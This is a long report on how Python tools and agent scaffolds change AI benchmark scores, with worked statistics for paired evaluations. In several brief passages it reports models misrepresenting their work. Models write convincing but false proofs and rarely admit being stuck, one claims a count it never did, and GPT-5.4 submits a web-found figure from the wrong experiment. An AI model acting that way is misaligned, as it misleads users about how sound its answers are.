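| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 45.4 | 81.5 → 78.8 |
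| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 58.6 | 77.9 → 57.8 |
| Average | 37.8 → 43.3 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 47.6 | 76.7 → 71.1 |

Every model left out more reference steps when it had Python, but the average increase was small, at 2.6 percentage points. For ten-step reference solutions, that is about one extra missing step in every four solutions. The models already left out nearly half the reference steps without Python.

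### More tool calls and different errors

The gap was wider when a model called Python more often. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues grouped the solutions by number of calls, from 0–3 up to 12 or more. For most models, solutions with more calls left out more steps, had lower step scores and lost more often in comparisons with the same model's text solution. Harder problems may explain part of this trend, because they probably need more calls and their solutions are harder to explain fully. The length and complexity of the code had no clear relationship with the number of missing steps.

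When models used Python, GPT-5 found fewer arithmetic errors in their solutions but, for nearly every model, more errors of logic, assumption and strategy. One would expect this if the interpreter does the arithmetic and the model skips part of the argument.

One of o4-mini's solutions shows such a gap. The problem is to find how many squares of a 7 × 7 board a chess king can visit without repeating one, if it can move to any neighbouring square except one in the same column. The model gave the correct answer, 43, but it derived only a weak bound and then wrote that a sharper count would give 43, without doing the count. The missing argument is that every move takes the king to a neighbouring column, so it alternates between odd and even columns. The even columns contain 21 squares, so the king can visit at most 21 of those and 22 others.

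The researchers also read 70 solutions that their measures had marked as high-risk, ten from each model, and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3 per cent. This confirms the problem occurs, but it doesn't show how common it is, because they had chosen the solutions most likely to have it.

### Did the models reason less well?

The two models that gained the most accuracy from Python, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, did not lose the pairwise comparison. The result was almost even for o4-mini, while Claude's solutions with Python won 58.6 per cent of the time. Claude ran code on 99.8 per cent of the problems, so heavy use of Python does not always make a solution worse in the judge's view.

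Claude's step score shows the opposite result, with a fall of 20.1 points that accounts for about half of the average fall across the seven models. Step scores are also a doubtful measure of sound reasoning, since GPT-5 had the highest accuracy but the lowest step scores, while GPT-4.1-mini had the highest step scores. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues note that models that score steps struggle to judge long chains of reasoning.

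The pairwise judge is instructed to count an "unoriginal" strategy as an error, so it could mark down an exhaustive search that fully settles the question. A reference solution may also leave out valid approaches, and the researchers acknowledge that a model that proves a result by another method then appears to have missed steps.

All three measures assess only the written solution. Reasoning models such as o4-mini and GPT-5 do much of their work before they write the solution, and may leave out steps they have already checked. The scored problems may also differ between the two versions. If the researchers scored each version on all its correct answers, the version with Python would include problems that the text version could not solve, and these are probably harder to explain. The study therefore gives good evidence that some written solutions rely on unproved computer searches, but weaker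 evidence that Python made the models reason less well.

A model can also reach a right answer through unsound reasoning when it doesn't use Python. In Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, Grok 4 was given an olympiad problem about a snail that must cross a board with hidden monsters. In several of ten attempts, it gave the correct minimum number of tries, three, but its strategy fails if two monsters are diagonally adjacent. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning shrinks for the best and largest models. All seven models in the PYMATH study are at least a year old, so the gap may be smaller for current models.

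### Two attempts to improve the solutions

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to treat code results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. GPT-5 preferred the resulting solutions to those written with Python and the original prompt in 52.7 per cent of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0 to 25.1 per cent, close to the 24.6 per cent GPT-4.1 scored without Python.

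The second remedy was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer in each pair over the other. The preferred answers came from the prompt above. GPT-4.1 made the rejected ones by rewriting parts of the same answers to skip steps and rely on the code's output. After training, missing steps fell from 49.9 to 46.6 per cent, and GPT-5 preferred the new solutions in 58.2 per cent of comparisons. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points, or six problems in 1,000, which could be chance. The step score fell from 85.9 to 83.3.

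The two answers in each training pair contained the same code and results. They differed only in the explanation, so the training may have taught the model to write fuller solutions rather than to reason better. A fuller solution is still useful because a reader can check it.

### Problems that need insight

Lin and Xu found that Python also helps with problems that depend on mathematical insight. They identified these by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rate problems from 1 (abstract and not solvable by computation) to 5 (a direct use of a standard algorithm). However, they graded only the final answers. Their result shows that code helps a model find answers to such problems, but it leaves open whether the model's reasoning is sound.

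Their own examples show the difference. One problem involves two related cubic polynomials with positive coefficients and asks for the largest λ such that at least one of their roots, *a* + *bi*, always satisfies |*b*| ≥ λ|*a*|. The model tried a simple case, which gave √3, and used Python to find the roots in a few others. It then argued that |*b*|/|*a*| is at least √3 for every non-real root.

Lin and Xu describe this as a move from exploration to rigorous proof, but the claim is false. The problem allows the polynomial *z*³ + 3*z*² + 3.01*z* + 1.01, which has the roots −1 ± 0.1*i*, so its ratio is 0.1. A valid proof has to use both polynomials together. The final answer, √3, is still correct, so a test of final answers would give the response full credit. The mistake is in the algebra rather than the code, and a model without Python could have made it too.

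The response to the polygon problem mentioned earlier has a smaller gap. For each pair of numbers, the program checks whether a function changes sign across an interval. A sign change guarantees a solution, but without one the function could still cross zero twice within the interval. The program's count of 940 is correct, but the response as Lin and Xu print it does not rule this out.

### What AIME measures when models have Python

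Every answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, and only that number is graded, so a model gets the same mark whether or not it justifies its answer. *AlgoTrace* (2025) quotes a problem that asks for the sum of all bases *b* above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. These numbers are *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7. A loop over bases up to 1,000 finds 21 and 49, which add up to 70. The loop doesn't rule out larger bases, but algebra does. Since 9*b* + 7 equals 9(*b* + 7) − 56, *b* + 7 must divide 56, so *b* can be at most 49.

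For other problems, a search is a complete solution. Problem 15 asks how many triples of positive integers up to 3⁶ have cubes that add up to a multiple of 3⁷. There are about 387 million triples, and a correct program that checks them all proves the answer. Without tools, Grok 4 found the answer in two of 100 attempts. Epoch AI recommends disregarding AIME and HMMT scores obtained with coding tools, because the organisers designed the problems for people working by hand.

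OpenAI (2025) gave a similar warning when it reported that o4-mini scored 99.5 per cent on AIME 2025 with Python. It said that a computer makes the exam meaningfully easier and that the score should not be compared with scores achieved without tools.

AIME 2025 also stops distinguishing between some models when they can use Python. OpenAI reports scores with tools of 98.7 per cent for gpt-oss-20b and 97.9 per cent for the much larger gpt-oss-120b. The two models differ more on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where they scored 71.5 and 80.1 per cent without tools. AIME with Python still tests whether a model can turn a problem into a working program, but both models do this almost perfectly.

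Strong models already get nearly full marks on such exams. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97 per cent on both AIME and HMMT in 2026.

### Tests that resist a simple search

Larger numbers can make brute force impractical. If the limit in Problem 15 were 3⁶⁰ instead of 3⁶, no computer could list the triples, and the model would have to find a formula or a much better algorithm. But it could still find a pattern in small cases and extrapolate without proving that the pattern holds.

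*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) combines large numbers with proofs. One problem asks for a formula for the number of certain graphs with three edges, valid for every genus *g* ≥ 2 (genus measures a graph's complexity). Follow-up questions ask for the values at *g* = 3, 8 and 10,000. Listing graphs may be enough for the first, but the last calls for a general method. One model gave the closed formula and earned all three points. Another gave a formula that still required a sum from 1 to *g* and earned two. A program could evaluate that sum at *g* = 10,000, so asking for a large value would not by itself distinguish the two solutions.

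The models in this benchmark could use Python, mathematical software and web search, and the mathematician who wrote each problem graded the proof. GPT-5.4 gave complete solutions to 49 per cent of the main problems and scored 75 per cent on the follow-up questions. The two scores cover different sets of problems, so the gap between them doesn't measure how often a right answer came with a faulty proof. But Schmitt and colleagues report that models almost never indicated that they were stuck and often produced convincing but incorrect proofs.

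Current models can write excellent proofs when asked. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2 per cent on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The best model available before the 2025 contest scored under 5 per cent on that year's problems. A model that submits only a computer search may therefore be able to write a proof as well.

Proofs are harder to grade than numerical answers. Human graders scored Claude Opus 4.6's proofs on the 2026 olympiad at 47.0 per cent. GPT-5.4 gave the same score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 66.1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own proofs 58.9 per cent. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes many university-level proofs that look sound but contain a few subtle, fatal gaps.

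Strict grading can expose such gaps. In its test on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) gives seven points for a complete argument and none if any essential step lacks a proof. One model writes the proof, a different model audits it, and three former medallists review the audits. Under this rule, the search up to 1,000 in the opening example would score zero, although its answer is correct.

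Lean can check each step of an argument automatically. *ProofGap* (2026) divides 3,015 exercises into 26,116 steps, and a model must prove each step in Lean. The results show which steps a model cannot justify, but they also depend on how well it writes Lean. In MathArena's test of research-level statements, GPT-5.5 proved only seven of 41 (17.1 per cent) in Lean, though it had scored almost full marks for olympiad proofs in ordinary language.

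Another option is to make code an explicit part of the task. *MathArena* (2025) does this for problems from Project Euler, a website that combines mathematics and programming. Its prompt requires the model to run code and allows up to 20 executions. A good score then shows that the model and interpreter can solve the problem together, which is what the test is meant to measure.

### When the answer is enough

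Often a user needs only the number. A growth rate, a loan repayment or a count of orders above £500 requires the right data and the right calculation, and a proof would add nothing. A program that checks every case is also enough when there are finitely many.

A missing argument matters more when the search covers only some of the cases, because the answer may be wrong. If Gemini's script had stopped at a starting number of 5, it would have found two sets and missed the third. A missing argument also matters when someone wants to apply the result to larger numbers, publish it as a theorem or teach the method. In these cases, the user can ask the model to prove that the search covers everything, then check that proof separately from the code.

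## How much of a score is due to the scaffold?

The scaffold's share of a score depends on which models and scaffolds are compared. Changing only the scaffold has moved a model's score by less than one percentage point in some comparisons and by more than 40 in others. The scaffold explains most of the variation when researchers compare similar models in very different scaffolds, while differences between models explain most of it when they compare strong and weak models in scaffolds that already work well. Most of this evidence comes from software repair, web research and customer service rather than calculation.

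### Main effects and interactions

The main effect of a scaffold is its average effect across models. Adding the same number of points to every model's score can't change their ranking. An interaction means that a scaffold helps some models more than others, which can change the ranking.

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source Python software, once with a minimal scaffold and once with a full one. The minimal scaffold had no retries or checks. The full scaffold shortened the context, retried failed tool calls, checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state. The table shows the percentage of bugs that two of their models fixed with each scaffold.

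| Model | Minimal scaffold | Full scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 63.5 | 59.25 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 65.5 | 59.0 |
| Average | 53.75 | 64.5 | 59.125 |

The full scaffold adds 10.75 points on average, while the choice of model makes an average difference of only 0.25. The gain is larger for GLM-5.1 (13 points) than for GPT-5.4 (8.5 points), which is enough to move GLM-5.1 from behind GPT-5.4 to ahead of it.

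*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, splits scores into these parts:

$$y = \mu + \alpha_{\text{model}} + \beta_{\text{scaffold}} + \gamma_{\text{model, scaffold}} + \varepsilon$$

Here *μ* is the overall average, *α* and *β* are the main effects, *γ* is the interaction and *ε* is the variation between repeated runs. For GLM-5.1 in the full scaffold, the average and main effects add up to 64.375. The actual score is 65.5, so the interaction contributes 1.125 points.

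Each score is based on 200 attempts, so GPT-5.4 leads by five successes in the minimal scaffold and GLM-5.1 leads by four in the full one. Variation between runs could explain this reversal, but it is much less likely to explain the scaffold's main effect.

The experiment tested three models with each of three scaffolds, giving nine average scores. The scaffold's main effect accounts for about 88 per cent of the variation among those scores, the interaction between scaffold and model for 9 per cent, and the model for 3 per cent. The design increased the scaffold's share, because the researchers chose models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard and deliberately left basic features out of the minimal scaffold. They don't claim that the proportions hold elsewhere.

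*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports a much larger reversal on 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. Claude did better than GPT in OpenHands but up to 30 points worse in three other scaffolds. The models started almost all repairs themselves, so success often depended on whether the scaffold returned a failure in a form the model could use.

### GAIA

GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions at two levels of difficulty, with three attempts per question. The first scaffold was a ReAct loop, the second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a complete plan before carrying it out. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

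The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold. A fault in the connection to Anthropic's service broke some of the Claude runs, mostly in the two scaffolds with planning. The first two columns of figures leave out the broken runs, and the last counts them as failures.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2, broken runs counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
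| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The largest gap is for Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56 per cent with ReAct and 84 per cent with the planner, actor and rater. These scores exclude the broken runs, and that may exaggerate the gap if the fault occurred more often on questions that were hard anyway. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap. The smallest gaps mean little, because the best of three scores will always be somewhat above the worst by chance.

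The ReAct scaffold also had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it lacked a text editor. Opus did about equally well in the two planning scaffolds, which had the same tools, so the tools could explain much of the gap between those scores and its ReAct score. But they can't explain why Haiku scored only 22.6 per cent on the easier questions when it planned everything first, well below its score with the planner, actor and rater.

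Before the experiment, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Claude models, the gap on the easier questions shrank as predicted, from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus, but Opus had the largest gap on the harder questions. All the models ran with extended reasoning turned off, so the gaps may differ in normal use.

Which model scored higher could also depend on the scaffold. On the harder questions, Gemini led Opus by about 69 to 56 per cent with ReAct, while Opus led by 84 to 75 with the planner, actor and rater. But if the broken runs count as failures, Opus scores only about 70 in the second scaffold, and Gemini leads in both.

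### τ-bench

In *τ-bench*, the agent deals with a simulated customer. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in the benchmark's four included scaffolds, using the same 15 retail tasks and one attempt at each. The table shows how many tasks each model solved.

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
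| Tool calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Tool calling with examples | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Text actions without reasoning | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o's success rate fell from 0.667 with tool calling to 0.400 with ReAct, a difference of four tasks. It tied with Sonnet in one scaffold and came last in another. But Sonnet solved two more tasks when the researchers repeated its tool-calling run with identical settings, which raised its success rate from 0.733 to 0.867. No model had a statistically significant difference between its best and worst scaffolds. ReAct was the worst scaffold for all three models, which is better evidence of a scaffold effect than any one model's gap.

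The same paper describes an extreme case in which the scaffold determined the whole score. In ComtradeBench, an agent has to collect trade-style records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and totals, and submit the rest. The standard scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, cleaned the records and submitted them. In a test on one task, all seven models submitted identical data.

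The researchers then left these steps to the models. Four models still submitted perfect data on all five runs, GPT-4o averaged 0.4 out of 1, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B scored zero. Llama scored zero mainly because it had trouble writing out the cleaned records, not because it made poor decisions about them. Testing every model in the same scaffold is therefore not enough, because the scaffold may perform the steps that the test is supposed to measure.

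### Do different scaffolds rank models alike?

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) asked how far different scaffolds agree on which models are best. They analysed 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public set of agent results. The runs covered 13 scaffolds, nine benchmarks and 54 models, counting the same model with different reasoning settings as different models.

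Their measure of agreement runs from 0 to 1. With many tasks, it is approximately:

$$\rho \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{model × scaffold}}}$$

The first variance measures differences between models that persist across scaffolds, and the second measures the interaction between model and scaffold. If the two are equal, agreement is 0.5. The scaffold's main effect does not appear because it can't change how the models rank.

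Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of using live websites, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing the results of scientific papers. The estimates are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95 per cent intervals are 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. Agreement also depends on which models are compared, since a small interaction can reorder nearly equal models.

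A leaderboard may therefore be reliable for choosing a complete agent but not for choosing a model. On a similar scale from 0 to 1, rankings of fixed model-scaffold pairs had a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994, while rankings of the models alone had a reliability of 0.148 to 0.841. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of any benchmark's model ranking by at most about 0.10, because more tasks don't show how the models would do in other scaffolds.

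### How a scaffold changed the method on CORE-Bench

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) corrects errors in CORE-Bench Hard and releases a version with 39 tasks. The agent receives a paper's code and data and must get the code working, then report particular results, many of them numbers. One of the scaffolds, CORE-Agent, is built on smolagents. The developer's own scaffold is Codex CLI for GPT-5.4 and Claude Code for the Opus models. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

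| Model | CORE-Agent | Developer's own scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3 | 94.9 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1 | 89.7 | 82.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 92.3 | 82.1 |

GPT-5.4 scored almost 44 points lower with CORE-Agent than with Codex CLI at the same reasoning setting. Opus 4.6 solved every task with CORE-Agent, so the drop was not simply due to a bad scaffold. Reasoning settings differed in some of the other comparisons, and each score comes from one run per task.

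The run records show that the models took answers from images of charts much more often in CORE-Agent. GPT-5.4 did so in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent in Codex CLI, and Opus 4.5 did so in 62 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in Claude Code. When the paper's code had run cleanly, 93 per cent of the answers read from charts were correct, but only about half were correct when the agent turned to a chart after abandoning the code.

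Agents also rewrote code more often in CORE-Agent, where they found the cause of a problem and fixed it directly in only 49 per cent of runs, compared with 82 per cent in Codex CLI. Across all the scaffolds, agents that fixed problems directly succeeded 95.2 per cent of the time, while those that rewrote the code from scratch succeeded 67.8 per cent. Part of the difference in success may arise because agents rewrite code when a problem is too hard to fix directly.

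On one task, the agent had to reproduce a measure of a classifier's accuracy. In CORE-Agent, the links to the data pointed to a folder that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a figure from the wrong experiment. In Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 ran the script, traced a crash to one setting, changed it and got the right answer. Opus 4.6 had the same broken links in CORE-Agent but repaired them and succeeded. GPT-5.4 therefore lost points in CORE-Agent partly because of a fault in the set-up that another model could work around.

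A model can get the same score in two scaffolds while solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1 per cent in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but it solved 12 of the 39 tasks in only one of the two scaffolds. With one run per task, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

### Evidence that the model matters more

In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified and found that the model mattered more than the scaffold. Changing the model within the SWE-agent scaffold changed the success rate by up to 51.5 percentage points. Changing the scaffold changed it by 19.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.9 for Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that scaffolds matter less as models improve.

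The decline across these three figures is less regular than it looks. The 3.8-point gap for Claude 4 Sonnet is between SWE-agent and OpenHands, but a third scaffold in the same data reached 76.8 per cent with that model, which widens the gap between the highest and lowest scores to 10.2 points. The gap for Opus 4.5 is between OpenHands and a fourth scaffold.

Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that agents with the same model both succeeded or both failed on 71 to 93 per cent of tasks, while agents with the same scaffold but different models did so on 47 to 88 per cent. Part of this difference follows from the overall scores, because two agents whose success rates differ by 51.5 points can agree on at most 48.5 per cent of tasks.

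All the runs came from leaderboard entries, and teams normally tune a scaffold to a benchmark before they enter it. The gap between scaffolds can be much larger when one of them is general-purpose. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite leaderboard results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 68 per cent of a smaller set of these bugs with SWE-agent but 34 per cent with a general-purpose scaffold.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) varied the model and the scaffold independently, running three models in two scaffolds, ReAct and structured tool calling, on tasks from eight scientific domains, for more than 25,000 runs. They measured each model's reasoning ability in each domain with separate test questions and used it to predict success. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the variation their statistical model explained,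 the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1 per cent, and the scaffold for 1.5 per cent.

This is strong evidence that switching between two simple loops made little difference to these models. But the models were far apart in ability, from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and neither scaffold included the checks and recovery steps in Zhang, Xu and colleagues' full scaffold. The text a scaffold puts in the prompt can matter more than the type of loop. When the researchers gave agents the first one or two steps of an earlier successful run, the agents did better at building machine-learning models. They got better at identifying molecules from spectra only when given nearly the whole solution. Worked examples had a similarly uneven effect in CodeAdapt.

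The choice of models can reverse the conclusion even on the same benchmark. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6 per cent in SWE-agent and 53.0 per cent in OpenHands, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 66.6 and 70.4 per cent. The model accounts for about 76 per cent of the variation among these four scores, the scaffold for 16 per cent and their interaction for 7 per cent. In Zhang, Xu and colleagues' experiment, where the models were closely matched, the model accounted for only 3 per cent.

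Scaffolds can also have large effects on individual scores even when their average effect is small. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that scaffolds had little average effect on safety scores, but the scaffold changed the score by 47.5 points for one combination of model and benchmark.

### How far the results apply to numerical tasks

CORE-Bench is the closest of these benchmarks to numerical work, although many of its difficulties come from installing software and running other people's code. Some of the scientific domains, such as molecular simulation and electrical circuit analysis, also involve calculation. ComtradeBench tests data collection and cleaning, but not calculation. GAIA had only 16 questions with attached spreadsheets or other documents, too few to compare scaffolds. τ-bench, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified test customer service, command-line work and software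 repair, respectively.

The finite element tests by Hamdi and colleagues are more directly numerical. Claude Opus 5 ranked first by pass^3 and GPT-5.6 Sol second with both SimpleAgent and OpenHands. But Kimi K3 fell from third with SimpleAgent to fifth with OpenHands, while GLM-5.2 ranked higher with OpenHands. Some of these changes could be due to chance, and the token limit explains part of Kimi K3's fall.

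Scaffold effects probably carry over best to long analyses with several files, where the agent has to recover from errors and keep track of earlier results. Calculating a growth rate or a loan repayment takes one or two turns, so memory, planning and recovery have little effect. The scaffold can still ruin a short calculation if it fails to run the model's code or return the output. It can also change which tools are available, as in E-Bench, where adding code execution changed the ranking of the top models.

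### The call to disclose the harness

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that scores on long agent tasks can't support comparisons between models unless researchers disclose the harness, or scaffold. They propose a harness card that lists the execution environment and limits, tools, context handling, retry rules, logs, checks on results and permissions. They accept model comparisons that use either the same scaffold for every model or a grid of at least two models and two scaffolds, with each model tested on each scaffold.

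Using a common scaffold makes models easier to compare, but the resulting ranking applies only to that scaffold. If everyone had used CORE-Agent on CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 would have seemed about half as capable as Opus 4.6, although it scored slightly higher in the other two columns of the table.

Another objection is that separating the model from the scaffold is artificial, because people use complete agents. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* that performance is a property of the two together. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept this when the goal is to choose an agent, but they object to presenting the agent's score as a measure of the model.

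A harness card would show that two scores came from different conditions, but not how much the difference affected them. Estimating that effect takes a grid of models and scaffolds with repeated runs. *When Agents Fail* (2026) uses one with four models, four scaffolds and, on most of its benchmarks, four attempts at each task. Grids are expensive, but using fewer tasks lowers the cost. Hardy and colleagues estimate that the full set of runs on their nine benchmarks cost more than $47,000, and that a balanced selection would rank models about as reliably for $19,000.

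## How should a score from a code-executing agent be read and reported?

Evaluators can use a score from a code-executing agent to measure how well the model calculates unaided, how well a particular product works, or how much the model could do with the best available help. Each of these needs its own test. To measure what code adds, evaluators should give the model the same items with and without it, and report both the totals and the items whose results changed.

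### Three readings of one score

Suppose an agent answers 70 per cent of a set of financial questions correctly. An accountant choosing software can take the figure almost at face value if the questions resemble the firm's work. A researcher studying the model's arithmetic learns little from it, because the interpreter did the arithmetic. A safety evaluator who wants to know the highest score the model can reach learns only that it is probably at least 70 per cent.

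| Question | Conditions to run | Inference that fails |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do unaided? | The bare model, with a good text prompt and enough tokens to reason at length | "The agent scored 70 per cent, so the model calculates well" |
| What does this product do? | The product with its normal tools and settings, several times on each of a set of typical tasks | "This product beat that one, so its model is better" |
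| What is the most the model can do? | Several scaffolds, tuned on separate practice items, with suitable tools and ample budgets | "The model scored 20 per cent in our scaffold, so it can't do these tasks" |

Zhang, Xu and colleagues rightly object that a single agent score can't measure the model, but evaluators can answer all three questions by running the conditions in the table.

A code-executing agent's score depends on both the programs the model writes and the arithmetic the interpreter does. Reading it as a measure of the model's own arithmetic can be a large mistake. On six-digit numbers, the scores of Liu and Ran's Python and text models differed by 57 points.

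Treating a model's score in one poor scaffold as the model's limit can be just as misleading. On CORE-Bench Hard, GPT-5.4 scored little more than half as high in CORE-Agent as in Codex CLI, so an evaluator who ran it only in CORE-Agent would have underestimated its ability.

### An evaluation design

A good comparison uses the same items in four conditions:

1. **Text only.** The bare model reasons in words and answers.
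2. **Code written but not run.** The model writes a program and works out its output in text.
3. **The same code run once.** The evaluators run that program and take its output as the answer.
4. **Full loop.** The model runs code, reads the output and revises its work.

Suppose a model scores 61 per cent when it reasons in words, 62 when it writes code that is not run, 68 when the code is run, and 70 in the full loop, which adds feedback and extra turns. Writing code instead of words then accounts for 1 of the 9 points gained, execution for 6, and feedback and extra turns for 2. The three-route experiment used the first three conditions, and most products use the fourth. The last 2 points are a net figure, because the protocol may lower the score and the benefit of feedback may hide that loss.

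Every condition needs the same limits on tokens and time. A ten-turn loop lets a model use more tokens to reason than a short text answer does, so part of the loop's lead could come from those extra tokens. Extra tokens can also favour text answers, as when long reasoning beat Python in Bai and colleagues' tests.

Equal limits can still be unfair if they are too tight for one condition. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, checked for this in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). It gave Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of eight million tokens in two scaffolds, then worked out how each agent would have scored with smaller budgets, counting unfinished runs as failures. The results with Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by eight million tokens, so METR repeated the test with 32 million, and the result barely changed.

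To learn about the model rather than one product, evaluators also need several scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues give a formula for how reliably a test ranks models:

$$R = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{model × item}}}{n_{\text{items}}} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{model × scaffold}}}{n_{\text{scaffolds}}} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{n_{\text{items}}\,n_{\text{scaffolds}}}}$$

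The last variance covers everything the other terms leave out. With one scaffold and a very large number of items, *R* equals the agreement between scaffolds described earlier. If the interaction between model and scaffold is as large as the lasting differences between models, *R* can't exceed 0.5 with one scaffold or 0.8 with four.

Varying the items also helps. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. For numerical work, a mix of word problems, financial tables and data files would support a broader claim than the same number of questions about growth rates.

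Picking the best of several scaffolds biases the reported score upward. If five scaffolds all have a true accuracy of 60 per cent and each is tested independently on 200 items, the highest score will average about 64 per cent by chance. Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing the scaffold on practice items and scoring it on new ones.

Each item also needs repeated runs. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who use five runs per task urge the US standards agency, NIST, to make repetition a basic requirement. The draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. For a paired comparison, the evaluator first calculates each item's success rate with code minus its success rate without code, *dᵢ*. The gain is the average of these differences, and its standard error is:

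$$\text{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *s_d* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of items. Five runs on each of 200 items still give *n* = 200. An evaluator who treated the 1,000 runs as separate items could report an interval less than half as wide as it should be.

Finally, evaluators should grade the formulation and the result separately. When the model answers in text, they can compute the expression it wrote and check whether it gives the right answer. When it answers in code, they can change the input data and run the program again. A program that only prints a number the model produced beforehand will return the same number, while one that does the calculation will return a new number, which evaluators can compare with the output of a reference program. A correct formulation with a wrong result points to an error in execution or reporting.

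A score alone does not show how an agent got its answers. An agent with web access might find a published answer to a numerical question, and a correct answer found that way is not evidence that the agent can calculate. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) recommends stating clearly in the task prompt what agents may do, and reviewing transcripts for cheating.

### A paired comparison on 200 items

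Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 items once in text and once with code, with these results:

| | Solved with code | Not solved with code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Solved without code** | 110 | 12 | 122 |
| **Not solved without code** | 30 | 48 | 78 |
| **Total** | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Accuracy rises from 61 to 70 per cent. The 158 items with the same result in both conditions contribute nothing to the gain, which comes from the 30 items solved only with code and the 12 solved only without it:

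$$\text{gain} = \frac{30 - 12}{200} = 0.09$$

The standard error depends mainly on how many items changed:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{30 + 12 - (30-12)^2/200}}{200} \approx 0.0318$$

The 95 per cent interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.8 to 15.2 points. McNemar's test checks whether the changes could be an even split by chance:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(30-12)^2}{30+12} \approx 7.71$$

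If code made no difference, an item that changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a statistic of 7.71 or more would occur about 0.5 per cent of the time. The usual 5 per cent threshold is 3.84. When only a few items change, an exact binomial test, which treats each change as a fair coin toss, is safer than this chi-squared approximation.

The totals alone would not be enough for this analysis. An evaluator who saw only 140 and 122 successes, and treated them as results from two separate sets of items, would get an interval of −0.3 to 18.3 points and could not rule out zero. The same totals are also compatible with very different patterns of change:

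| Solved only with code | Solved only without code | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 9 points | 5.0 to 13.0 |
| 30 | 12 | 9 points | 2.8 to 15.2 |
| 78 | 60 | 9 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |

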